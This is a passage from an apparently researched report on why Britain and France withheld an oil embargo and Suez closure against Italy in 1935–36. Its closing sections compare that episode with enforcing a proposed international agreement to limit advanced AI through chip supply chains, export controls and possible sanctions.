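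If the big companies had stopped, smaller ones might have replaced them. The American economist Charles Kindleberger later wrote that the large American firms gave up the Italian trade because the public was watching them, and that small ones then hired tankers and sold petrol to the Italian army at a large profit. Ristuccia points out that Kindleberger wrongly believed the League had imposed an oil embargo and gave no sources for prices or for what the companies did. His account is still plausible as a prediction, because a small trader had less reputation to lose and would have broken no law. More recently the New Statesman repeated the general argument that American companies could have supplied Italy even if the League had carried out its embargo.

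Whatever the companies had promised, the Italian government prepared for a shortage by stockpiling oil and discouraging its use at home. Receipts from vehicle licences fell in 1936 by 12.7 per cent for lorries and 8.8 per cent for cars, which suggests that private motoring declined.

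## Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

British and French ministers said they held back because Mussolini might go to war, because the fleet could not count on enough help, and because American companies could replace any oil that League members withheld. Each reason had some truth in it, but Smith describes contemporary critics of very different politics who suspected others. Clement Attlee, who became Labour leader that autumn, blamed British imperialism, and David Lloyd George, the former prime minister, blamed cowardice. Leo Amery, a Conservative who opposed sanctions, hinted in his memoirs that ministers had staged the whole affair to get rid of the League before they rearmed.

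The government's private records do not support Amery. On 25 November 1935 Hoare told Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet secretary, that backing away from an oil embargo would ruin the government and smash the League, and that he would resign if the Cabinet rejected one. The next day a committee of ministers and service chiefs heard that the French anti-aircraft guns at Toulon had no crews, that France would not begin to mobilise until after an attack, and that British anti-aircraft ammunition in the Mediterranean would not last through a long fight. Hoare thought the Italians were blustering, but said the committee could not ignore them while an oil embargo was under discussion.

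Ministers probably did believe in the danger, because they also spoke of it to one another in secret, where they had little reason to repeat an excuse invented for Parliament. But they could also have welcomed it as a reason for doing what they wanted to do anyway.

### Keeping Italy as a partner against Germany

In April 1935 the leaders of Britain, France and Italy met at Stresa and agreed to oppose Germany if it broke any more treaties in a way that endangered peace. Italy was unlikely to keep this agreement, known as the Stresa front, if it was humiliated.

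France probably acted mainly to keep Italy as a partner against Germany. When Flandin held up the oil embargo on 2 March 1936 by asking for another attempt at peace, he did not tell the Committee of Eighteen his most pressing reason, Mussolini's threats. According to Smith, Mussolini had threatened to leave the League and Locarno, refuse to sign a naval treaty, and treat the military agreement between Badoglio and Gamelin as void. After German troops entered the Rhineland, Flandin called, in the Italian representative's presence, for an end to sanctions and a return to the Stresa front.

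Fear of Germany could also push France towards the League, however. According to Dulanty, Eden told the Dominions' representatives on 24 December 1935 that new worries about German military power had made the French keener to involve the League. If France might one day need the League's help against Germany, it had a reason to make the League work against Italy.

The British also wanted to keep Italy's friendship. Smith finds that throughout the crisis the Cabinet was reluctant to alienate Italy so much that the two countries could not co-operate later, and that it therefore waited too long to take a firm line and lost its best chances of dissuading Mussolini. But Britain had already damaged the Stresa front in June 1935 by signing, without the consent of France or Italy, an agreement that allowed Germany to build a larger navy.

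Ministers also refused to make concessions to regain Italy's friendship in the spring of 1936, when the German danger was much plainer. On 19 March the Cabinet decided it was too early to lift sanctions. Neville Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, warned that doing so before peace was in sight would cause "political trouble in the country". In a letter of 2 May he called it "intolerable" to let bygones be bygones and bring Italy straight back into the front. The wish to keep Italy as a partner explains a good deal of British caution in 1935, but it mattered less than other considerations by the time the Cabinet supported an oil embargo.

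### Fear of what would follow Mussolini

Mussolini had destroyed the legal opposition in Italy, and some people feared that if sanctions brought him down, disorder or communism would follow. In October 1935 the French writer Henri Massis and dozens of other right-wing intellectuals published a manifesto against sanctions, which they described as a coalition of the forces of disorder against Italy. In Britain, Smith notes, admiration for Mussolini went well beyond Sir Oswald Mosley's small fascist movement.

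There is little evidence that fear of communism in Italy decided British policy on oil. In Smith's account of the Cabinet meeting of 26 February 1936, opponents of an embargo spoke of trade, Hitler and the strain on the fleet, but not of communism. The Italian Communist Party was illegal and small, with its leaders in prison or exile. Ministers could have feared chaos without expecting the communists to win, and that fear may have made some of them more willing to compromise with Mussolini. But they had already accepted sanctions that they hoped would drain his reserves, which would be strange if their main concern was to keep him in power.

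### Trade and the oil companies

Runciman, the President of the Board of Trade, had his dissent from the February decision recorded, and he could point to real losses. British coal exports to Italy fell from 420,373 tons in December 1934 to 19,098 tons in December 1935, according to a report in Papers Past that attributed the loss to sanctions. Their value fell from about £349,000 to £14,000. Opponents of an embargo argued in Cabinet that British trade and investments in Italy might never recover if Britain estranged the Italians further.

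But Britain lost about 95 per cent of this coal trade without any League embargo on coal. Ministers had worried about miners' jobs when they discussed sanctions in October, and by the end of the year most of the damage they feared had already happened. An oil embargo would have added to British losses, but Runciman failed to persuade his colleagues that this was a good enough reason to reject it.

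The British government owned most of the shares in the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Hansard records that in December Josiah Wedgwood asked in the Commons whether the government would stop the company from supplying the Italian government. French newspapers suggested that British ministers were hesitating to protect the company's profits. Hoare used this suspicion to argue for the embargo. On 2 December he told the Cabinet that Britain had to dispel the rumour and show that it would play its full part.

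A similar accusation against France rests on its exports. Papers Past's *Why France Opposes Oil Sanctions* reported official figures showing that France sold Italy more petrol in November 1935 than in the previous ten months combined. Italy also took some 70 per cent of French lubricating oil exports. French traders profited from the delay, but the November surge cannot explain why Laval had insisted on mild sanctions in September, and it was more likely a result of French policy than a cause.

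### The election and public opinion

In the first half of 1935 about 11.6 million people answered the Peace Ballot, an unofficial poll organised by the League of Nations Union. More than 10 million supported economic measures against an aggressor. Military measures, if they became necessary, were supported by 6.8 million and opposed by 2.4 million. Respondents chose to take part and were probably more favourable to the League than the average voter. Even so, the result does not suggest that the public had ruled out force.

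Strang argues that by-elections in 1934 and 1935 convinced the Cabinet that it would suffer a crushing defeat in the general election if it did not impose sanctions. In his account, the government adopted Labour's promise to defend peace through the League, while its political, diplomatic and military leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy.

Labour found this policy hard to attack. At its conference on 2 October, 95 per cent of the votes went to a resolution supporting sanctions, and its pacifist leader, George Lansbury, resigned soon afterwards. The government's manifesto called the League the "keystone of British foreign policy" and promised no wavering over Ethiopia. Baldwin told the Peace Society, "I give you my word that there will be no great armaments." On 14 November voters elected 432 members pledged to support him, against 154 for Labour and 21 opposition Liberals.

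The election campaign gave ministers a reason to impose sanctions and to avoid any that might lead to war. They could also postpone a decision on oil until after the vote, since the Committee of Eighteen was not due to discuss a date for oil sanctions until two weeks later. But if votes had been their only reason for supporting the League, they could have stopped once they had won. Less than a month after the election, Hoare did agree to give Italy large parts of Ethiopia, but public anger forced the government to abandon the plan. Baldwin was still worried about public opinion in February 1936, although the next election could be more than four years away.

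### Ministers, officials and service chiefs

Holt uses British policy in 1935 to compare several explanations of how governments make foreign policy. One is bureaucratic politics, in which policy results from departments competing for their own interests. Holt finds that departments did compete, but with little effect on the outcome. Domestic politics had more influence. Ministers knew that the public wanted action against Italy, but they had to decide for themselves how much was safe.

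In Holt's account, British ministers relied mainly on their judgement of what other states would do, and they insisted on acting together with France because they worried about Britain's military weakness. The service chiefs could describe the likely losses and Vansittart could press for a settlement, but ministers had to weigh this advice against the demand for action.

Holt's article stops in 1935, but events the following spring fit its argument. Eyres Monsell and Runciman both argued against an oil embargo on the grounds one would expect from their departments, and the Cabinet overruled them. Foreign Office officials disagreed about closing the canal. Smith reports that Owen O'Malley, Maurice Peterson and William Strang thought closure was worth the risk if it deprived Mussolini of "the full fruits of aggression". Five of their colleagues replied that Britain was in no position to fight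 the war that might follow. Vansittart agreed with the five, and the advice to close the canal had no effect on ministers.

### Which reasons came before the decisions

On 10 September 1935, Hoare, Eden and Laval ruled out closing the canal, so a reason that appeared only later cannot have caused that decision. By then the fleet had left Malta because of the danger from Italian aircraft, the British had warnings that Mussolini might fight, and France had made its military agreements with Italy. Although Baldwin did not call the election until October, ministers already had the results of the Peace Ballot. All of these could have affected the decision.

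The legal argument against closing the canal is less convincing as the real reason. Ministers knew of the 1888 convention before the war, but Eden relied on it publicly in May 1936, when he had to defend a decision made eight months earlier.

American supply was a reason for leaving oil off the list of banned exports from the start, not an excuse that ministers made up in December. In October the Committee of Eighteen had restricted the list to goods that League members largely controlled. But ministers did not yet have measurements of how much oil American companies could replace. When Baldwin told the Commons that stopping oil was "extraordinarily complicated", in a speech reported by *Oil Sanctions* on 12 December, no League committee had yet studied Italy's stocks or the tankers available to it. A few days later, Evening Post's *Defence of Hoare* (1935) reported that he had decided oil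 sanctions were "not practical politics". It named no source, and ten weeks later Baldwin himself persuaded the Cabinet to accept an embargo. If he did say this in December, he either changed his mind afterwards or was describing the politics of the moment.

### What happened when an obstacle eased

If an obstacle was the real reason ministers held back, their policy should have changed when it shrank, unless something else still stood in the way. The American obstacle seemed to shrink on 15 November, when Hull condemned the growing trade in oil and other war materials. As Smith puts it, an effective oil embargo was "an unsettling prospect in London, Paris and Rome". The Cabinet's discussions in late November were mainly about war, and on 2 December it agreed to support an embargo in principle but put peace talks first. Hull had made the embargo look more useful, and Mussolini therefore looked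 more likely to resist it.

Britain then became less isolated. Greece, Turkey and Yugoslavia had promised by Christmas to help if Italy attacked, and their ambassadors had told Laval so. Eden still put off the oil question. On 9 January he asked the Cabinet to support an embargo if it was likely to work and other countries gave firm military assurances. On 15 January, according to Smith, ministers refused to take any initiative because they still feared war, though they let Eden support an expert inquiry.

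The new promises had not changed British minds, but French help was still limited, so this does not prove that the British had never cared about allies. On 14 January, *Oil Sanctions* quoted a *Daily Telegraph* correspondent who described "only the slenderest working arrangement" with France, which would let the British use French naval bases, docks and workshops but little else. By early February Eden could tell the Commons that eight governments, including the British and French, agreed on how Article 16 of the Covenant required members to support one another, but that agreement was still far short of sending ships.

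The clearest change came in late February, when ministers had lost most of their fear of an Italian attack. They decided to support the embargo even though the experts' report and the Senate committee's vote had strengthened the case that it would not work. Doubts about American supply were therefore not enough to stop them once they feared war less. According to Dulanty, on the morning Eden explained the decision to the Dominions' representatives, he also told them in strict confidence that Britain was about to move two ships out of the Mediterranean. The navy may have wanted the ships elsewhere, but ministers who expected a sudden attack would hardly have weakened the fleet just as they backed an embargo.

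By then, too, the Italians were winning, and the opposition had made oil a question of the government's good faith. On 24 February, two days before the Cabinet met, the Labour member H. B. Lees-Smith told the Commons that Eden should propose an embargo at Geneva and let any country that objected take the responsibility. He called the embargo a test of "the sincerity of Britain and the League", according to Papers Past's *Pressure on Italy*. Baldwin's colleagues no longer expected an attack, so they could support the embargo, but he persuaded them mainly by warning of the political damage if they refused.

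Smith doubts that the decision reflected much hope of stopping Italy. He thinks only Eden still believed it could be done, and that by forbidding him to take the lead the Cabinet reduced the danger that the League would impose the embargo. The instruction certainly had this effect, but it may also have come from the long-standing habit of not getting ahead of France, so it does not prove that ministers hoped the attempt would fail.

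British policy on the canal never changed. On 6 April, after Italy had beaten the last large Ethiopian army, Eden suggested calling the Committee of Eighteen to consider further sanctions, including closure of the canal if necessary. Smith thinks Eden may have wanted to jolt his colleagues into acting. His colleagues all rejected closure and had grave doubts about any new sanction. They let him talk about additional sanctions in debate, but only so that the government would escape blame at home if the existing ones failed.

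Some obstacles to closure had eased by then, since the railway had reached Matruh and Britain had promises of Mediterranean support. But closing the canal still meant stopping Italian ships by force, and the service chiefs now wanted to bring ships home. The Cabinet's refusal in April is therefore consistent with a sincere fear of war. It also makes doubts about effectiveness look less important, since closure was the measure ministers rejected most firmly and whose effectiveness they doubted least. American suppliers could not have undermined closure as they could an oil sanction, and Eden later said that closure was the only measure that could have worked at once.

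### How doubt and danger reinforced each other

On 27 November 1935 Hoare circulated a Foreign Office memorandum which pointed out that Italy could store no more than three or four months' supply of oil. It added that "it is during those three or four months that our weakness is greatest". An embargo would therefore give Mussolini a reason to attack on the first day but would not deprive him of the fuel to do so until the following spring, and the fleet would be exposed until then.

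Ministers therefore wanted good evidence that an embargo would succeed before they ran the risk, and in January they still made this a condition of their support. According to *Embargo on Oil*, they also knew that the existing sanctions were becoming more effective, which gave them another reason to wait. But evidence that an embargo would work also increased the danger of war, since Mussolini had little reason to fight over one that American companies could defeat.

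This made the problem worse than a simple comparison of risk and benefit would suggest. In the notation used earlier for Mussolini's threat, the expected gain from an embargo is its benefit times its chance of success, *qV*, minus the harm from war times the chance of an attack, *pC*. If the chance of attack rises in proportion to the chance of success, so that *p* = *kq*, the expected gain becomes *q*(*V* − *kC*). When *kC* is greater than *V*, this is a loss, and it grows as the embargo becomes more likely to work.

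The real relationship was less regular, but the calculation helps explain why no amount of research on tankers could have settled the question for a minister who feared war. To make an embargo worth trying, the government had to reduce *k*, the danger that came with a given chance of success. A firm French commitment to fight beside Britain would have reduced it. So would a well-founded belief that Mussolini was bluffing, which is roughly what the Cabinet had by the end of February.

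Ministers could honestly stress different objections at different times. In November, when American help looked possible, they had more reason to talk about war. In February, when they feared war less, opponents of the embargo relied on the objection about American supply. Although it is suspicious that some objection was always available, the two dangers were connected. Chamberlain saw the same risks but reached a different conclusion. In a meeting with Hoare, Eden and others on 29 November, he argued that if Mussolini's threats succeeded, the Americans would stop helping and sanctions would crumble. He thought that Britain should, if necessary, take the lead on oil.

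### Prudence and unwillingness

Smith gives the fullest defence of the government. He argues that refusing to go to war to stop a war was sensible, and that only Britain prepared for the military consequences of sanctions. He also says ministers took the lead at Geneva even though Eden was the only real enthusiast for the League among them. He accepts that their lead was neither bold nor effective, but thinks the League had never been strong enough to do what its supporters expected, because its members put their own interests first. He recalls Baldwin's view that sanctions, taken to their logical conclusion, meant being willing to face war.

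Mattioli is much harsher. According to Indra, he accuses the League of caring little about Ethiopia and of drawing out its decisions until Italy won, because it cared more about keeping the war out of Europe. Indra objects that this account fails to distinguish the League from Britain and France, and cites the American historian George Baer for the view that the British and French governments deliberately caused the delay while they looked for a settlement outside the League. Baer stresses that the League could not compel its members to act and that they had joined in sanctions for different reasons. These points fairly correct Mattioli's account of who was responsible, but they do little to excuse Britain and France, since deliberate delay by the League's two leading members is at least as serious as slowness in the League itself.

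Prudence explains the decision on the canal better than the decision on oil, because closing the canal could have started a war within hours. If the British government had wanted an oil embargo and only doubted whether it would work, it would hardly have waited until late January for an expert inquiry, or pressed France so lightly for the use of its ports. It could also have asked Washington, privately if Hull insisted, what American companies would do once League members stopped selling oil to Italy. Britain did some of these things late and others hardly at all, which suggests that most ministers were not eager to remove the obstacles.

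Their caution also made Mussolini's position easier. Smith reports that by early November Drummond had assured Mussolini that Britain did not intend to go beyond economic sanctions. The assurance probably made a sudden Italian attack less likely. Mussolini also learned from it that the British would not close the canal, more than seven weeks before Laval said so in public.

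## Cutting off supplies to a state that broke an AI agreement

Britain and France could have closed the Suez Canal, Italy's main route to the war, and League members normally sold Italy most of its oil. Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI might similarly be able to cut off supplies to a state that broke the agreement, because only a few companies make the hardware it would need. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted one in detail. The United States and China have also used their control of chips and minerals against each other, which gives some idea of how governments behave when they control supplies that another country needs.

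### Which supplies are concentrated

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain with very few firms at each stage.

| Supply | Who makes it | Where the makers are based |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip designs | Nvidia, for the vast majority | United States |
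| The most advanced processors | TSMC, about 90 per cent | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML alone | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies | Mainly South Korea and the United States |

China has its own chip industry, but a much smaller one. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports on a July 2025 letter from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China. He expected Huawei's manufacturer to produce 200,000 AI processors that year, while American companies planned to install more than 14 million.

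These supplies are more concentrated than oil was in 1935, but an embargo on them would take longer to hurt. Italy had to keep replacing the oil it burned, whereas chips keep working after deliveries stop. Scher and colleagues put their typical life at a few years. They also estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a violator kept up that pace, it could get about nine times as much out of the same chips after two years. An embargo would stop the violator from adding chips, but might not stop the project that caused the alarm.

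### What the proposals include between trade measures and force

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside it.

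A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, governments would first try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military action.

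*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies more on deterrence. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which major powers hold back from dangerous AI projects because rivals could sabotage them, for instance by cyberattack. The paper presents this as a way to avoid conflict and denies that it advocates attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if companies learned to protect their projects from sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Governments would then have to choose, as Britain did over the canal, between using force and relying on measures that would not work quickly.

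Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions and attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the 1998 bombing of Iraq, while *Superintelligence Strategy* draws an analogy to nuclear deterrence. The comparison with Italy is this report's inference from the events of 1935–36 and is not taken from either proposal.

### Whether the target would call it an act of war

Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, members would promise in advance not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. But Italy had also accepted Article 16, and its officials still called an oil embargo a military measure. A government that had broken its main promise under an AI agreement would probably break this one too, and countries outside the agreement would not have made it.

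Listing the steps openly could also make the first one look more threatening. Italian newspapers could only predict that an oil embargo would lead to a blockade, but a government facing a chip embargo under this draft could point to a provision under which military strikes may follow sanctions. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the steps explicitly strengthens deterrence. That is plausible before anyone breaks the agreement, but a state that has already broken it would have more reason to see a trade ban as the start of an attack.

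Recent experience is more reassuring. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded with its own trade measures rather than force. But the United States imposed them to stay ahead of a rival, and it did not threaten to bomb Chinese data centres if the restrictions failed.

### Whether someone else would supply the target

The United States, the main supplier outside the League in 1935, would be a founding member of this agreement, which is a real improvement on the League's position. But members of a coalition can still undercut one another if their rules differ. Business Live's *China bought nearly $40bn in chip gear despite Western curbs* (2025) describes a congressional investigation which found that Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading makers of chipmaking machines in 2024, 66 per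 cent more than in 2022. American, Dutch and Japanese rules did not match, so foreign toolmakers could sell to some Chinese firms that American toolmakers could not supply.

A country can also rent chips without importing them. Chinese companies use data centres in South-East Asia, and Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to limit such access. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that offers Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. They also generally need one to sell to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,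 Thailand and Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on.

The new limit would be far too loose for the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete a training run large enough to fall under their ban. At the same efficiency, 750 would need about 16 days. The American rule was not meant to enforce such a ban, so governments would need a much stricter limit. They would also have to agree on it before a crisis, since a violator could rent a lot of computing power while they negotiated.

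### How the United States has used its hold on chips

American policy on selling chips to China changed repeatedly in 2025 and 2026:

- **April 2025:** The government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier rules. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- **August 2025:** Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.
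- **November 2025:** The White House told other agencies that it would not allow sales of the B30A, a newer reduced chip, according to a report carried by ARY News' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025).
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent fee. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January to permit them case by case.

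From December 2025 to May 2026 the department approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026). Few seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s there (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). The most advanced American chips remained banned.

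The US allowed sales of H200 chips to China partly because it feared that a ban would push China to make its own chips sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Moolenaar disagreed, arguing in a letter reported by The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* that Huawei's recent progress depended on illegally obtained foreign components and that its next chip would probably be worse. China was reducing its dependence on foreign chips anyway. In late 2025 it reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, and to remove foreign ones if the building was less than 30 per cent complete. A country that expects a chip embargo can stockpile chips, as Italy did with oil, and can also build factories to make its own.

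The clearest parallel with 1935 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on it to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). If so, an official delayed enforcing existing rules against one company to protect wider relations, much as the British Cabinet put peace talks before oil sanctions. But the US government issued its rule on rented chips on the day Trump left to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, so negotiations did not always stop it from acting.

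### Who would bear the retaliation

Mussolini could threaten British ships, but unlike China today, he controlled no supply that Britain badly needed. China refined 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

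China used this position in 2025. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April, after Trump announced new tariffs. On 9 October it issued much broader rules, which would have covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Trump threatened a 100 per cent duty on Chinese goods and a ban on selling China critical software. About three weeks later he met Xi in South Korea, and both sides backed down. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025).

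The truce was barely holding in late November 2026. China had extended its suspension of the October rules to 10 January 2027, when the wider trade truce was due to end. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), it had also suspended until 27 January an earlier ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China still required export licences and banned sales to American military users. The United States had just announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

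If China broke an AI agreement and lost its supply of chips, it could therefore hurt manufacturers in every country that joined the embargo. It could also use its licences to spare countries that stayed out, which would give each government a reason to leave the embargo to others. Taiwan would face the greatest military danger, as Britain's fleet did in 1935, and an attack on it could destroy the factories that made the embargo possible. An AI agreement would need a more generous version of the League's plan for sharing trade losses, and firm promises of military help made in advance.

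### What would start the embargo

Scher and colleagues would treat any unauthorised training above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the violator intended or show in advance that sanctions would succeed. The second requirement held up the League's oil embargo.

The council could call for sanctions but would still not have to. All its decisions to act would need consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a council member accused of a violation. The United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself, or even an inspection, whereas the League found Italy in breach without needing Italy's vote. Other governments could still impose their own sanctions or take Protective Actions if they had credible evidence, but without a joint decision, each of their allies would have to choose whether to follow.

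Scher and colleagues mention a technical alternative that they leave out of the draft. Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they run only while several countries continue to approve them. An embargo would then begin when governments stopped giving approval, and it would also affect chips the violator already had. No government would have to propose a start date, which none was willing to do in 1936. But secure locks might take two to five years to develop, and older chips would keep working unless their owners let someone modify them.

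### More resolve than in 1935, or less

The best reason to expect more resolve is that the states imposing the embargo would be protecting themselves. British ministers saw little direct British interest in Ethiopia. A government that believed a foreign AI project might kill its citizens would accept much heavier losses, and a greater risk of war, for even a modest chance of stopping it. That resolve would last only as long as leaders believed in the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt development. A violator would also insist that its project was safe, and some governments would want to believe it.

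The best reason to expect less is that the countries most able to build such a system are also the most able to retaliate. In 2025 the United States and China each gave ground within weeks when the other threatened supplies it needed. This is weak evidence of what they would do in a real emergency, because it was a trade dispute and neither had broken an agreement on which the other's survival might depend. But Italy's clear breach in 1935 was not enough to bring oil sanctions or closure of the canal. The United States and China would probably cut off a smaller country that could not withhold supplies they needed. Against each other, they would be more likely to begin with partial restrictions and negotiate, while the violator went on using the chips it already had.
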